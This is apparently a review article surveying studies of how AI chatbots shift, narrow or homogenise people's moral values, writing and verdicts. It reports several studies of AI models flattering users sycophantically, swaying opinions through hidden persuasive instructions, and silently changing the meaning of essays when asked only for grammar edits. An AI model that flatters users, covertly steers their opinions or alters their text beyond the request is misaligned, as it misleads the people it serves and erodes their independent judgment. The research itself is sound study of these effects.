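Participants then rated 11 proposed policies, including legal euthanasia, compulsory organ donation and a ban on most private gun ownership. Lyu and colleagues linked stronger deontological leanings to less willingness to vote for each policy. They argue that people who care most about not doing wrong prefer to leave things as they are. The rise in utilitarian leanings had no consistent effect on views of the policies. The researchers had predicted this, because people who agree that consequences matter most can still expect different consequences from the same law.

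### Conforming to an AI's answers

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, a person heard several others give the same wrong answer to a simple question before answering it. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted this method to 18 trolley-type dilemmas, with 165 participants in four groups. One group joined video calls with six actors who gave identical scripted answers. Two groups heard recordings in a robotic voice that they believed came from an AI system. One of these groups heard only an answer to each dilemma, and the other also heard a sentence or two of moral reasoning. The control group answered without hearing anyone else.

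On the study's measure, where a lower score means more conformity, people scored 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers. The difference between the first two scores was not statistically significant. In interviews, some participants described the AI that gave only answers as poorly trained or soulless. Some who heard the other AI's reasons said it knew more about ethics than they did.

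Participants answered each question both aloud and on a private form. With the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% with the other AI. People seem to have gone along with the human majority in public while keeping their own views. If an AI's reasons persuade people privately, it could reduce the variety of privately held moral views more than social pressure does. The study had no follow-up, so it is unknown whether the change lasted.

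The conformity score is hard to interpret. Venerina and colleagues define a low score as agreement with "predicted" answers, but they take those from the control group, which had heard no one else's answers. They also describe the scripted answers as deontological but later conclude that the AI's reasoning drew people toward utilitarian decisions. The comparison between spoken and written answers does not depend on these definitions, so it is more reliable.

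An AI can also make opinions more divided. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people in Japan about two trolley problems and then showed them ChatGPT's arguments for the opposite verdict. At first, 65% approved of diverting the trolley and 27% approved of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. After the arguments, about 32% reversed their view on diverting the trolley and 37% on pushing the man. There was no control group, so some might have changed their minds anyway. If both sides had reversed at the same rate, approval would have moved to 55% and 44%, leaving people more evenly divided.

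### From one-sided assistants to ordinary ones

These experiments are best read as an upper estimate of the effect of a short session with an ordinary product, because the researchers made their assistants far more one-sided than products usually are. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong manipulation to find out whether someone could use such a tool to shift opinion. In early tests, their assistant tended to give in to participants who argued firmly for the other side, so they inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence to hold it to its assigned position. Without that instruction, the assistant would have been more sycophantic and probably less influential. Bhat and colleagues call their opinionated assistant an "analytic extreme".

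Effects in everyday use could be larger than those measured in these experiments. Most of the experiments tested a single session, and the views of people who consult an assistant every week might shift further. The models used, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, are also now several generations old.

A model may still influence people's opinions when nobody tells it to persuade them. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 participants in which people talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The researchers told the model to hold one position or the other, without instructing it to persuade. Opinions moved toward whichever position it held, and moved further when that position was pro-feminist. The model flattered and accommodated nearly everyone, but this was not associated with how much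 people's opinions changed. When the researchers gave the model no position, opinions still moved in the pro-feminist direction.

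## Three chatbots as neutral thinking partners

Most of the assistants in those experiments argued for a position, but someone with a hard decision may only want help thinking it through. Frantzi and colleagues' result without an assigned position suggests that such help could also influence people. Other experiments could not test this because they used a neutral chatbot only as the point of comparison. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change US defense spending. Those who talked to a chatbot that framed the issue around particular values chose differently from those who talked to a neutral one, but this doesn't show what effect the neutral one had.

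Rahman and colleagues tested neutral assistants directly and measured common shift and convergence separately. They recruited 200 US adults online and assigned 50 to each of four groups. In each of the session's three phases, participants read a dilemma that someone had posted on Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a short questionnaire about their own values.

One dilemma was the job offer in another city described earlier. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. In the last, a 23-year-old has signed a lease two hours from home, although he pays half his family's rent and provides most of the care for a sibling with a learning disability. The researchers chose posts in which personal goals conflicted with commitments to others, and varied the order of the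 posts between participants.

The groups differed only in the second phase. Three groups discussed the dilemma with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, without being told which. They could move on after sending five messages or after ten minutes. The hidden instructions named no values and described the chatbot as a thinking partner, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them". Every conversation opened with the same ready-made message, which asked what was worth considering, so that participants would not begin by revealing an opinion that a sycophantic chatbot could echo.

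The fourth group, the control, read a fixed text of about 350 words under the same "AI assistant" label and could not reply. For each dilemma, a language model had combined answers from the same three models into one text that restated the considerations already in the post.

### Schwartz's circle of values

The questionnaire comes from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His theory identifies ten broad values that people in many cultures recognize and arranges them in a circle. Neighboring values have compatible goals, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Schwartz (2022) explains that people can pursue both power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), but usually not in the same act. The ten values fall into four groups, which Rahman and colleagues divided into a personal and a social side.

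| Group | Values | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to Change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Personal |
| Self-Enhancement | Achievement, power | Personal |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Social |
| Self-Transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Social |

*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) splits the ten values into 19 narrower ones, each with three one-sentence portraits. Respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much each person described is like them. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of whether chatbots can infer their users' values, reproduces some of the portraits. "It is important to her to have ambitions in life" measures achievement, and "It is important to her to take care of people she is close to" measures benevolence.

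Rahman and colleagues divided the 57 portraits into three sets of 19 and used a different set in each phase, so nobody rated the same portrait twice. In a pretest with 100 people, each set gave results close to those of the full questionnaire. The sets still differed by up to 0.37 points on Openness to Change and Self-Enhancement, about as large as the effect the researchers later found. The researchers balanced the order of the sets across the groups and adjusted for these differences, which should not have biased the comparisons.

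After subtracting each person's average rating, they combined the four group scores into one measure:

personal focus = (4 × Openness to Change + 3 × Self-Enhancement) ÷ 7 − (Conservation + Self-Transcendence) ÷ 2.

The weights match the number of portraits in each group. A score of zero means a person weighs both sides equally, and a positive score means they put personal values first.

### A shift toward personal focus

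Before the second phase, all four groups leaned slightly toward social values, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47. After the chats, all three chatbot groups leaned toward personal values on average. Personal focus rose 0.43 points more with ChatGPT than in the control group, 0.38 more with Claude and 0.31 more with Gemini. These differences equal 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 baseline standard deviations. Rahman and colleagues note that effects of this size are typical of experiments designed to change people's values, which Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) reviewed in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*.

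Most of the change came from Self-Enhancement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control. Only three portraits measured it in each phase, so this is equivalent to rating each of them about half a point higher. Participants' relative scores for Self-Transcendence fell mainly because they rated the portraits higher overall, not because they said they cared much less about other people.

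The three chatbots shifted people's values in nearly the same direction. Rahman and colleagues placed the four groups of values around a circle, with Openness to Change at 0°, Self-Transcendence at 90°, Conservation at 180° and Self-Enhancement at 270°. Pure personal focus lies at 315°, halfway between Self-Enhancement and Openness to Change. The average change pointed to 300° for ChatGPT, 298° for Claude and 290° for Gemini. The control group moved about a third as far, toward 17°.

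The close match is less precise than it looks, because each chatbot's angle has a margin of error of roughly 20°. The sizes of the shifts are also uncertain, because the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.37 points between chatbots, which is as large as the average shift. One chatbot could therefore have had twice the effect of another without the study detecting it.

Participants' ratings of the chatbot's quality, likeability and trustworthiness did not significantly predict how much their own values shifted.

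### The shift had gone one task later

In the third phase, everyone spent about six minutes advising on a new dilemma without AI. The chatbot groups' differences from the control group shrank to between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. Scores in the chatbot groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the control group's score rose by 0.11, so the control group's rise accounted for about a third of the narrowing. The published p-values imply a margin of error of about 0.26 points either way, so the results don't rule out a lasting shift of 0.2 points for any of the three chatbots.

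Rahman and colleagues argue that a brief shift can matter because people often consult chatbots while making a decision, and the values on their mind at that moment guide the choice. This is plausible, but the researchers did not score which option participants recommended, so it is unknown whether the shift changed anyone's verdict.

If it did, a common shift in priorities could make verdicts either more or less alike. Suppose people advise taking the job whenever their personal-focus score is above some threshold, and these scores follow a bell curve. If half of them would normally advise taking it, an upward shift of 0.45 standard deviations would raise that to 67%, and the chance that two people agree would rise from 50% to 56%. If only 30% would, the same shift would raise that to 47%, and agreement would fall from 58% to 50%. In both cases, the distances between people's priorities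 stay the same.

### Did people become more alike?

To measure dispersion, Rahman and colleagues treated each person's four group scores as a point and calculated its distance from the average of everyone else in the same group. They compared how these distances changed in the chatbot groups and the control group.

They also separated the direction of people's priorities from their strength. Someone who rates Self-Enhancement one point above their average and Conservation one point below has stronger priorities than someone whose ratings are 0.2 points above and below, but in the same direction. Someone with the reverse of the first person's ratings has equally strong priorities in the opposite direction. If only strength converges, people become more alike in how strongly they favor some values over others, but they can still rank those values in different orders.

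The table compares the three chatbot groups, taken together, with the control group. Negative numbers mean that dispersion fell relative to the control. The table leaves out 12 people who gave all four groups of values equal weight in at least one phase, because their priorities then had no direction.

| What was compared | Right after the chat | One task later | One task later, as a share of initial dispersion |
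|---|---|---|---|
| Whole profile | −0.127 (p = 0.267) | −0.346 (p < 0.001) | −26.7% |
| Direction only | +0.143 (p = 0.037) | −0.038 (p = 0.601) | −4.8% |
| Strength only | −0.075 (p = 0.446) | −0.255 (p = 0.004) | −39.0% |

Right after the chat, when the common shift was largest, people's priorities varied more in direction than those of the control group. A pull toward one position would have the opposite effect, although the result is only marginally significant. One task later, there was no detectable difference in direction, but people's priorities had become more similar in strength.

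The later narrowing is hard to interpret. It became clear only after the common shift had faded, during a task with no AI, and Rahman and colleagues offer no mechanism for it. Nearly half of it came from an 11.5% rise in the control group's dispersion, while dispersion in the chatbot groups fell by 7.6% to 22.4%. The result held under several other definitions of dispersion and when the researchers removed any single participant. But all these checks use the same control group, so they cannot show whether its rise was due to chance.

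The lack of convergence in the direction of priorities is also uncertain. The estimated narrowing was 5.2°, but the study could reliably detect only a change of 22.8° or more. For the dispersion of whole profiles, it could reliably detect only a change of at least about 25% of the initial level for each chatbot. If the chatbots had pulled everyone toward a position two points above the average starting score for personal focus, an average shift of 0.375 would mean that people moved about 19% of the way there, and dispersion on that score would fall by 19%. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

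### What the advice kept from the conversation

The written advice is a second place to look for convergence. Rahman and colleagues compared each participant's advice with the messages their chatbot had sent them, and with those the same model had sent another participant about the same dilemma. The share of the advice's distinct content words that appeared in the chatbot's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the participant's own conversation, and the advice was also closer in meaning to that conversation. The longest matching sequences averaged only about one and a half content words, so participants were not copying whole sentences.

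The researchers take this as evidence that participants adopted words and ideas from their chatbots. But some of the influence may run from participant to chatbot, because a chatbot responds to what the user types. A participant who worries about the sibling's care will ask about it, receive replies about it and then write about it. Their advice would resemble their own conversation more than other participants' conversations, even if the chatbot had contributed nothing new.

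If people took ideas from their chatbots, they drew on similar material. Replies from the same model to different people about the same dilemma had an average embedding similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the participants' own messages. Length probably explains some of the gap, because chatbots write much more than their users and longer texts on the same subject tend to share more content.

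Even so, the advice did not detectably converge. The distance between one person's advice and the rest of their group's advice on the same dilemma changed by almost the same amount as in the control group. The dilemma explained 81% of the variation in a two-dimensional map of the texts, while the choice of chatbot or fixed text explained 0.6%. Like the embedding scores discussed earlier, these measures could miss a change in the recommendation itself.

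ChatGPT users' advice did become more focused on a few ideas, but that effect disappeared by the next task too.

### Why people moved toward Self-Enhancement

Rahman and colleagues suggest that the common direction reflects the models' WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) outlook, because people in WEIRD societies tend to put more weight on autonomy, achievement and personal interests. If people absorbed that outlook, three models trained in similar ways would push them in the same direction.

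The values models express do not fit this explanation well. In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) had four models from 2023 fill in the same questionnaire. All four favored universalism and self-direction, and gave achievement and power less weight than a sample of 53,472 people from 49 countries did. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) reports similar priorities in eight newer models, which chose between pairs of values. Power or hedonism came last in all eight. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose universalism in 92% of the comparisons that included it, and chose power in 5% of the comparisons that included power.

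Models may express different values when discussing a real problem than when answering a questionnaire, but the evidence suggests that those values are even further from Self-Enhancement. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, compared ten models' questionnaire answers with their responses to concrete dilemmas. Nine models gave power lower relative priority in the dilemmas, and all ten gave benevolence higher priority. If participants had simply absorbed such values, their Self-Enhancement scores should have fallen.

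The conversation may instead have drawn participants' attention to the personal side of each dilemma. All three posts come from someone who wants something for themselves and feels held back by other people's needs. A participant who has spent five messages on that person's salary or career might be more likely to say that ambition matters, whatever the chatbot's priorities. The study can't show whether this happened, because the researchers compared the wording of the messages and not the values they emphasized. They also checked the length of the replies and how much participants wrote, but not whether the chatbots had stayed neutral.

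Time is another possible explanation. The second phase took 12.4 to 13.7 minutes in the chatbot groups and 9.1 minutes in the control group. Chatbot users also had to write about the dilemma before giving advice, while the control group only read. The experiment therefore shows that discussing a dilemma with a neutral chatbot has a different effect from reading a short AI text, but it doesn't show that the chatbot's choice of considerations caused the difference.

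The control group is a particular problem for measuring convergence because everyone in it who had the same dilemma read the same AI text. If that text made its readers more alike, the comparison would hide a similar narrowing among chatbot users. A group that saw no AI would show how much both conditions had changed people.

### What a larger replication could overturn

A replication could overturn the central finding by adding a control group that spends the same time thinking and writing about the dilemma alone. If that group moved as far toward personal focus, the cause would be reflection on these dilemmas, not the AI. If it didn't move, the evidence that neutral assistants shift priorities would be much stronger. A replication could also test whether the direction of the shift depends on whose story people hear, by using dilemmas in which the person asking for advice has the social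 obligation on their side and someone else has the personal ambition.

A larger sample could also reverse the result on convergence. This experiment had little chance of detecting a 10% narrowing in the direction of people's priorities, though a narrowing of that size would matter if it happened to millions of users. The narrowing in strength could disappear if dispersion did not rise in the new control group.

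The conclusion that the effect is temporary is based on one session and one further task, so it may not hold for people who consult a chatbot every few days. These people would also usually ask about their own lives, and often start by saying what they want to do. Personal stakes could make the shift larger, while sycophancy could move people in different directions.

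## Moral wording and moral verdicts in AI-edited text and advice

People who discussed a dilemma with a neutral chatbot used some of its words and ideas in their own advice, but their advice did not detectably converge. Many people adopt an AI's words more directly by asking a chatbot to polish their writing. This could make their moral framing more alike while their verdicts stay as varied as before.

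*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) used more than 880,000 texts to measure how AI editing affects the variety of people's writing. Nature Human Behaviour published the study in August 2026. Its first author, Zhivar Sourati, also led the opinion article that makes the general case for concern.

### How much AI editing narrows style

The researchers scored every text on five measures of complexity. Four describe vocabulary, such as the share of words that are distinct and the number that occur only once. The fifth is the average distance between words that depend on each other grammatically. For each month, they calculated the variance of each score across texts, then averaged the five variances. A low average means that the texts were similarly complex, whatever they were about.

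The researchers collected 318,490 short stories from Reddit, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 abstracts of computer-science papers, dating back to January 2018. Variance fell in all three collections after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The abstracts' variance was already falling, but it fell nearly three times as fast after the release. Average scores rose over the same period, so the writing shifted in a common direction as well as becoming more alike. The share of AI-written text helped to predict later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles. The researchers had no comparison group of writers without access to AI, so something else that changed around the same time could explain part of the fall.

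A controlled test gives better evidence that AI editing narrows style. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, for example by rephrasing them or correcting the grammar. They reported statistically significant falls in variance of 21% to 50%, which correspond to falls in standard deviation of about 11% to 29%. In the small model of pull, a w of 0.11 to 0.29 with no sycophancy would have the same effect. The one exception in the main results was that Llama's grammar corrections made the abstracts about 23% more varied, although that change was not statistically significant.

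The rewriting appeared to keep the core content. The researchers compared embeddings of each text before and after rewriting, and 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs by hand and rated their similarity of meaning at an average of 2.97 out of 3. This small check covered only the Reddit stories, which usually don't take a moral position that rewriting could remove.

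### Why this is evidence about expression

Sourati and colleagues also studied texts by people who had answered questionnaires about themselves. For moral values, they used Facebook posts by 2,691 people who had completed a questionnaire on the five moral foundations. They trained classifiers to predict from the posts whether each person scored high or low on each foundation, then tested the classifiers on AI-rewritten versions of the same posts.

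After rewriting, the classifiers' average score fell from 0.640 to 0.578 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random guessing would score 0.521, so rewriting removed about half of what the wording had revealed about the writers' moral values. In a similar test on speeches in the US Congress, rewriting removed about 42% of what the wording had revealed about the speaker's party. The errors also leaned in one direction. The classifiers more often took Republicans for Democrats, and more often credited Facebook users with stronger moral concerns than the users had reported.

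In this test, AI rewriting changed only the outward signs of the authors' moral values, because the authors had written their posts and answered the questionnaire before any model edited the posts. Anyone inferring a population's moral views from AI-edited posts could therefore find a narrowing even if no author's beliefs had changed. The complexity measures are even weaker evidence of belief, since two people can write equally complex sentences for and against abortion.

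The effect on individual words was uneven. People who scored high on loyalty used slightly more words about friends, and this correlation fell from 0.075 to 0.060 after rewriting. It was no longer statistically significant, so the researchers call it weakened, but it was already tiny. The correlation between purity and religious words was stronger and persisted, at 0.206 before rewriting and 0.211 after.

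### When an edit changes the meaning

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) argue that AI editing changes the meaning of a text. They had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's comments. The students' own revisions were small and went in many directions. The models' revisions were larger and shifted the essays in the same direction, toward support for self-driving cars, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections.

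One student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion. A similarity score based on embeddings could easily miss this change.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Fifty-five could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked, and about half of these relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. People who used the chatbot only for information or comments wrote essays much like those written without AI.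 Participants chose how much to use it, so some heavy users may have had weak opinions to begin with.

### The same verdict on different grounds

A chatbot that gives advice offers reasons as well as a verdict, and its reasons can differ from those of people who reach the same verdict. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people and seven models judge 500 short items from ETHICS, a widely used set of moral test questions, and record their reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. Any two of the people agreed on 88.1%.

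In one item, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and hears that the driver doesn't have to because the car is stolen. Everyone rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant, since a thief owes the toll like anyone else. All models called it morally wrong, which is a judgment of the theft. Across all items about duties and excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the three leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%).

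The models' reasons differed from people's in other ways. When people named a principle behind their judgment of an excuse, they most often chose keeping promises (26.9% of mentions). The models chose it far less often and put more weight on harm, respect and justice. On everyday wrongs, both groups mentioned harm most often, but respect made up 25.7% of the leading models' mentions and 18.4% of people's.

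The table compares how closely the raters' reasons matched. In the first two rows, raters could choose several principles, and the score is the number of principles both raters chose divided by the number either chose. In the last two rows, raters chose a single category, and the score is how often they chose the same one.

| Reasons compared | Between people | Between the three leading models | Between people and models |
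|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Why an excuse fails or holds | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

People's reasons overlapped with the models' almost as much as with one another's. The middle column matters more for moral homogenization. The leading models' reasons were much more similar to one another than people's were, so people who consult different models would still hear a similar moral framing. The study had only five human annotators, however, with a broadly Central European background, and a larger, more mixed group would probably have disagreed more. Machidon and colleagues also warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, but that matters less here because users read the stated reasons.

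### Models beside online advice forums

Models and people can also describe a problem in similar terms but give different advice. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, Tom van Nuenen compared four small models with the top-voted comments on 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship advice forum. The models used terms such as "red flag" about as often as the commenters but were much less likely to tell the poster to leave the relationship. The top comments scored 0.58 on a measure of how far advice favored leaving over staying, while the models scored between 0.20 and 0.40.

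The models were cautious even when they recognized harm. In 891 posts, all four models classified the problem as harmful, yet their average score was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the top comments. When a woman described a partner who tracked her location and restricted her friendships, the top comment began, "This is textbook abuse. Leave." A model's reply suggested an open conversation about how his behavior made her feel.

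The gap was widest on 153 posts where at least 70% of the comments used the language of leaving. The top comments scored 0.87 and the models 0.34 to 0.57. Van Nuenen concludes that the models are cautious however clear the case is. But he selected these posts because commenters had said to leave, which pushes the human score up. Every model also favored leaving by 0.14 to 0.20 more on these posts than on the full set, so they responded to the situation, though less strongly than the commenters.

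Van Nuenen does not treat the forum as a standard of good advice. Its voting system rewards blunt and confident answers, and its members may be harsher than most people's friends. Someone who switches from the forum to a chatbot exchanges one concentrated set of norms for another. Moral views could become more alike if users of many forums with different norms all made the same switch.

### Growth and connection

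In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined whether different models' advice leans toward the same values. They used 5,728 two-option dilemmas from four Reddit forums. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped the resulting 2,288 values into four broad values: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose an option in every dilemma.

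The researchers measured how often each model chose one value over another when the two conflicted. A value's winning rate is how often the model chose it, averaged across the other three values, so 50% means no preference. Connection had the lowest winning rate in all three models. The table shows how many percentage points higher growth's rate was.

| Forum | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
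|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 12.5 | 15.9 | 19.9 |
| Friendship | 33.7 | 34.5 | 32.5 |
| Careers | 18.1 | 20.5 | 23.9 |
| Advice from men | 16.2 | 14.1 | 19.0 |
| Advice from women | 6.9 | 9.1 | 13.0 |

Three models lean the same way in these figures, but the researchers did not collect human choices for the same dilemmas. People might lean toward growth just as much, or more. The relationship forum suggests this is possible, since its commenters urged people to leave far more often than van Nuenen's models did. In that case, the models would look individualistic when forced to choose between two options but still be less individualistic than the people they replace.

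The result also complicates the explanation for why neutral chatbots moved people toward personal focus. The models in the previous section gave benevolence higher priority when discussing concrete dilemmas than when answering questionnaires. Chen and colleagues found the opposite emphasis, with achievement ahead of connection by 7.5 to 15.1 points. How a researcher presents a dilemma and labels its options evidently affects which values a model seems to hold.

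### What happens when people disagree

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models' verdicts with people's on 1,618 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole". They had GPT-4o-mini retell each dilemma without the forum's usual style, so that models would be less likely to recognize it or side with the narrator. They then asked each model for as many verdicts as there were human judgments of that dilemma, and compared the shares of model and human verdicts that found the behavior acceptable.

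Of the single models, the GPT models came closest to people, with an average gap of 25 percentage points between the share of people and the share of model answers giving a verdict. The gap was small when nearly everyone agreed, but rose to about 34 points on dilemmas that split people almost evenly. If people split exactly 50 to 50, a 34-point gap means that a model gave its more common verdict in about 84% of its answers. Two people picked at random would then agree half the time, while two answers from the model would agree at least 73% of the time.

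When Russo and colleagues drew answers from a mixture of models, the gap on the most divisive dilemmas was still about 30 points, and two answers from the mixture would agree at least 68% of the time. Spreading users over more models would therefore preserve only a little more variety on these dilemmas than having them all use one.

The models also drew on fewer values. Russo and colleagues extracted the values from every written justification and sorted them into 60 types. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values appeared in both lists, but autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and only 5.5% of people's. Using a different measure, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that models' value profiles were similarly narrow, clustering tightly at the edge of the range found among people.

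The difference was smaller within a single dilemma, where the researchers measured variety with normalized entropy. This measure is 0 when every justification appeals to the same value and higher when the appeals are spread more evenly. People averaged 0.57 and the models 0.46. This suggests that the models lose variety partly by appealing to the same few values in every dilemma, while the values people appeal to depend more on the case. The human judgments all came from one English-speaking forum, so a wider population might show a larger gap.

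### Could shared wording lead to shared verdicts?

Shared wording could change verdicts by making some considerations easier to think of than others. Suppose a town is deciding whether to open a homeless shelter, and a resident writes a letter objecting because the council once promised the neighbors it wouldn't open one. If the resident edits the letter with a chatbot that usually rewrites such objections as concerns about harm and respect, the final version might not mention the promise, and the resident might eventually stop considering it.

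Models offer a narrow range of considerations. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 essays from New York Times debates with essays by five models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but giving up on sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument, while others wrote about religious purification or the futility of trying to control life.

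The models also made similar supporting points. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. Newspapers invite contributors to a debate partly because they disagree, so ordinary people would probably repeat each other more than these writers did. Asking the models for varied answers helped, but even then a typical model covered only about half of the main arguments people had made.

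Some evidence suggests that the considerations in view affect the verdict. Before each answer, Russo and colleagues gave models a list of values drawn at random from those that people on the forum tended to use for that topic. The gap between models and people on the most divisive dilemmas fell from 31 points to 5, even though the lists did not reveal the human verdict and a model could have changed only its justification. This shows that changing the values put forward can change a model's verdicts, but people may hold on to their views more firmly.

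For people, the best evidence is still from the autocomplete experiments, but those assistants argued for one side.

Machidon and colleagues' results suggest that verdicts depend only loosely on reasons. The leading models' principles for everyday wrongs overlapped about 64% more than people's, but their verdicts on all the items agreed only slightly more often, at 91.2% compared with 88.1% for people. The items may have been too easy to show a larger difference, since people already agreed so often. Similar reasons might matter more on divisive questions, where Russo and colleagues found that the models' verdicts varied much less than people's.

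### Could disagreement survive but become harder to express?

The evidence that AI editing hides disagreement is better. In the experiment on money and happiness, heavy users wrote more essays that took no side. Kim and colleagues found that 76.1% of human essays on two-sided questions took a strong position, compared with 63.4% of the models' essays. After AI editing, the Facebook posts and congressional speeches revealed less about their authors' values and party, which had not changed.

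This could still affect beliefs indirectly. Someone who reads many cautious, similarly worded letters about the shelter might think the town mostly agrees and become less willing to object. None of these studies tested whether readers draw that conclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues surveyed participants about their writing and their attitudes to AI, so their survey does not show whether the people who wrote neutral essays had neutral opinions.

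Comparisons of public text before and after 2022 show that vocabulary can change without much else changing. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) tracked petitions on Change.org, which released an AI writing tool in some countries before others. The word "implement" had the largest proportional rise in petition titles, reaching about 4% of them. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) found many vocabulary changes in students' answers from an online course, but no meaningful change in their broader topics.

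Words people pick up from AI may not last, either. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) found that podcast speakers used "delve" more often after ChatGPT's release and then returned toward their earlier habits. The reversal coincided with the free release of GPT-4o and with growing awareness that the word was typical of AI writing. People can evidently drop a word once they notice where it came from, but they may find it harder to notice that a moral consideration, such as a broken promise, is missing.

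These comparisons followed general vocabulary and topics, so they cannot show whether people now use a narrower range of moral words.

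## One model answering a world values survey in many languages

A chatbot used worldwide could preserve moral differences between countries if it learned the outlook of each language's speakers from their texts. An Egyptian writing in Arabic and a Dane writing in Danish would then get different moral advice. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested whether this happens with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

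Vicario and colleagues used 13 questions that appear in both the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Respondents rate how far an act, such as divorce or accepting a bribe, can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The researchers put the questions to the model in the languages that the surveys had used in about 90 countries and territories. They asked each question ten times per language and averaged the answers.

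Some countries ran their surveys in several languages, so the researchers weighted the model's answers by each language's share of the questionnaires. For Nigeria, English counted for 55%, Hausa for 28%, Yoruba for 14% and Igbo for 3%. They could then compare each country's average answers with the model's, and measure how far apart any two countries were:

distance = √(average squared difference between the two countries' answers).

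Suppose people in one country average 8 on divorce and 7 on euthanasia, while people in another average 4 and 3, a gap of 4 points on each question. If the model answers 7 on both questions in the first country's language and 6 on both in the second's, the gap between its answers is 1 point on each.

### Closer between groups, not within them

The model's answers varied considerably with the language, but the differences did not follow language families. The answers matched survey averages best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Compared with the surveys, the model's answers narrowed the differences mainly between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world. Within each of those two groups, differences between countries tended to be slightly larger than in the surveys, except between countries that share a language.

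That exception follows from the method, because Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia all ran their surveys in Arabic alone. The model's answers for these seven countries are therefore identical. Random variation between runs cannot explain the shrinkage elsewhere, because it would tend to increase the differences between languages. The size of the shrinkage is harder to judge, since Vicario and colleagues show it as a matrix of country pairs without giving an average.

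If users all move toward the model's answers with the same pull, w, and the model is not sycophantic, the gap between two countries' averages on a question becomes

(1 − w) × survey gap + w × model gap.

With a survey gap of 4 points, a model gap of 1 and w = 0.2, the survey gap falls by 15%, to 3.4 points. The spread of views among people who use the same language falls by the full 20%, because they all hear the same answer. So even a model that perfectly reproduced the differences between countries would narrow the range of views within each one.

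### Four kinds of moral question

Vicario and colleagues sorted the 13 questions into four domains, according to how the gap between the surveys and the model varied across countries.

| Domain | Acts | Model compared with the surveys | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civic norms | Claiming benefits wrongly, dodging fares, cheating on taxes, taking bribes | Much stricter almost everywhere | Nearly disappear |
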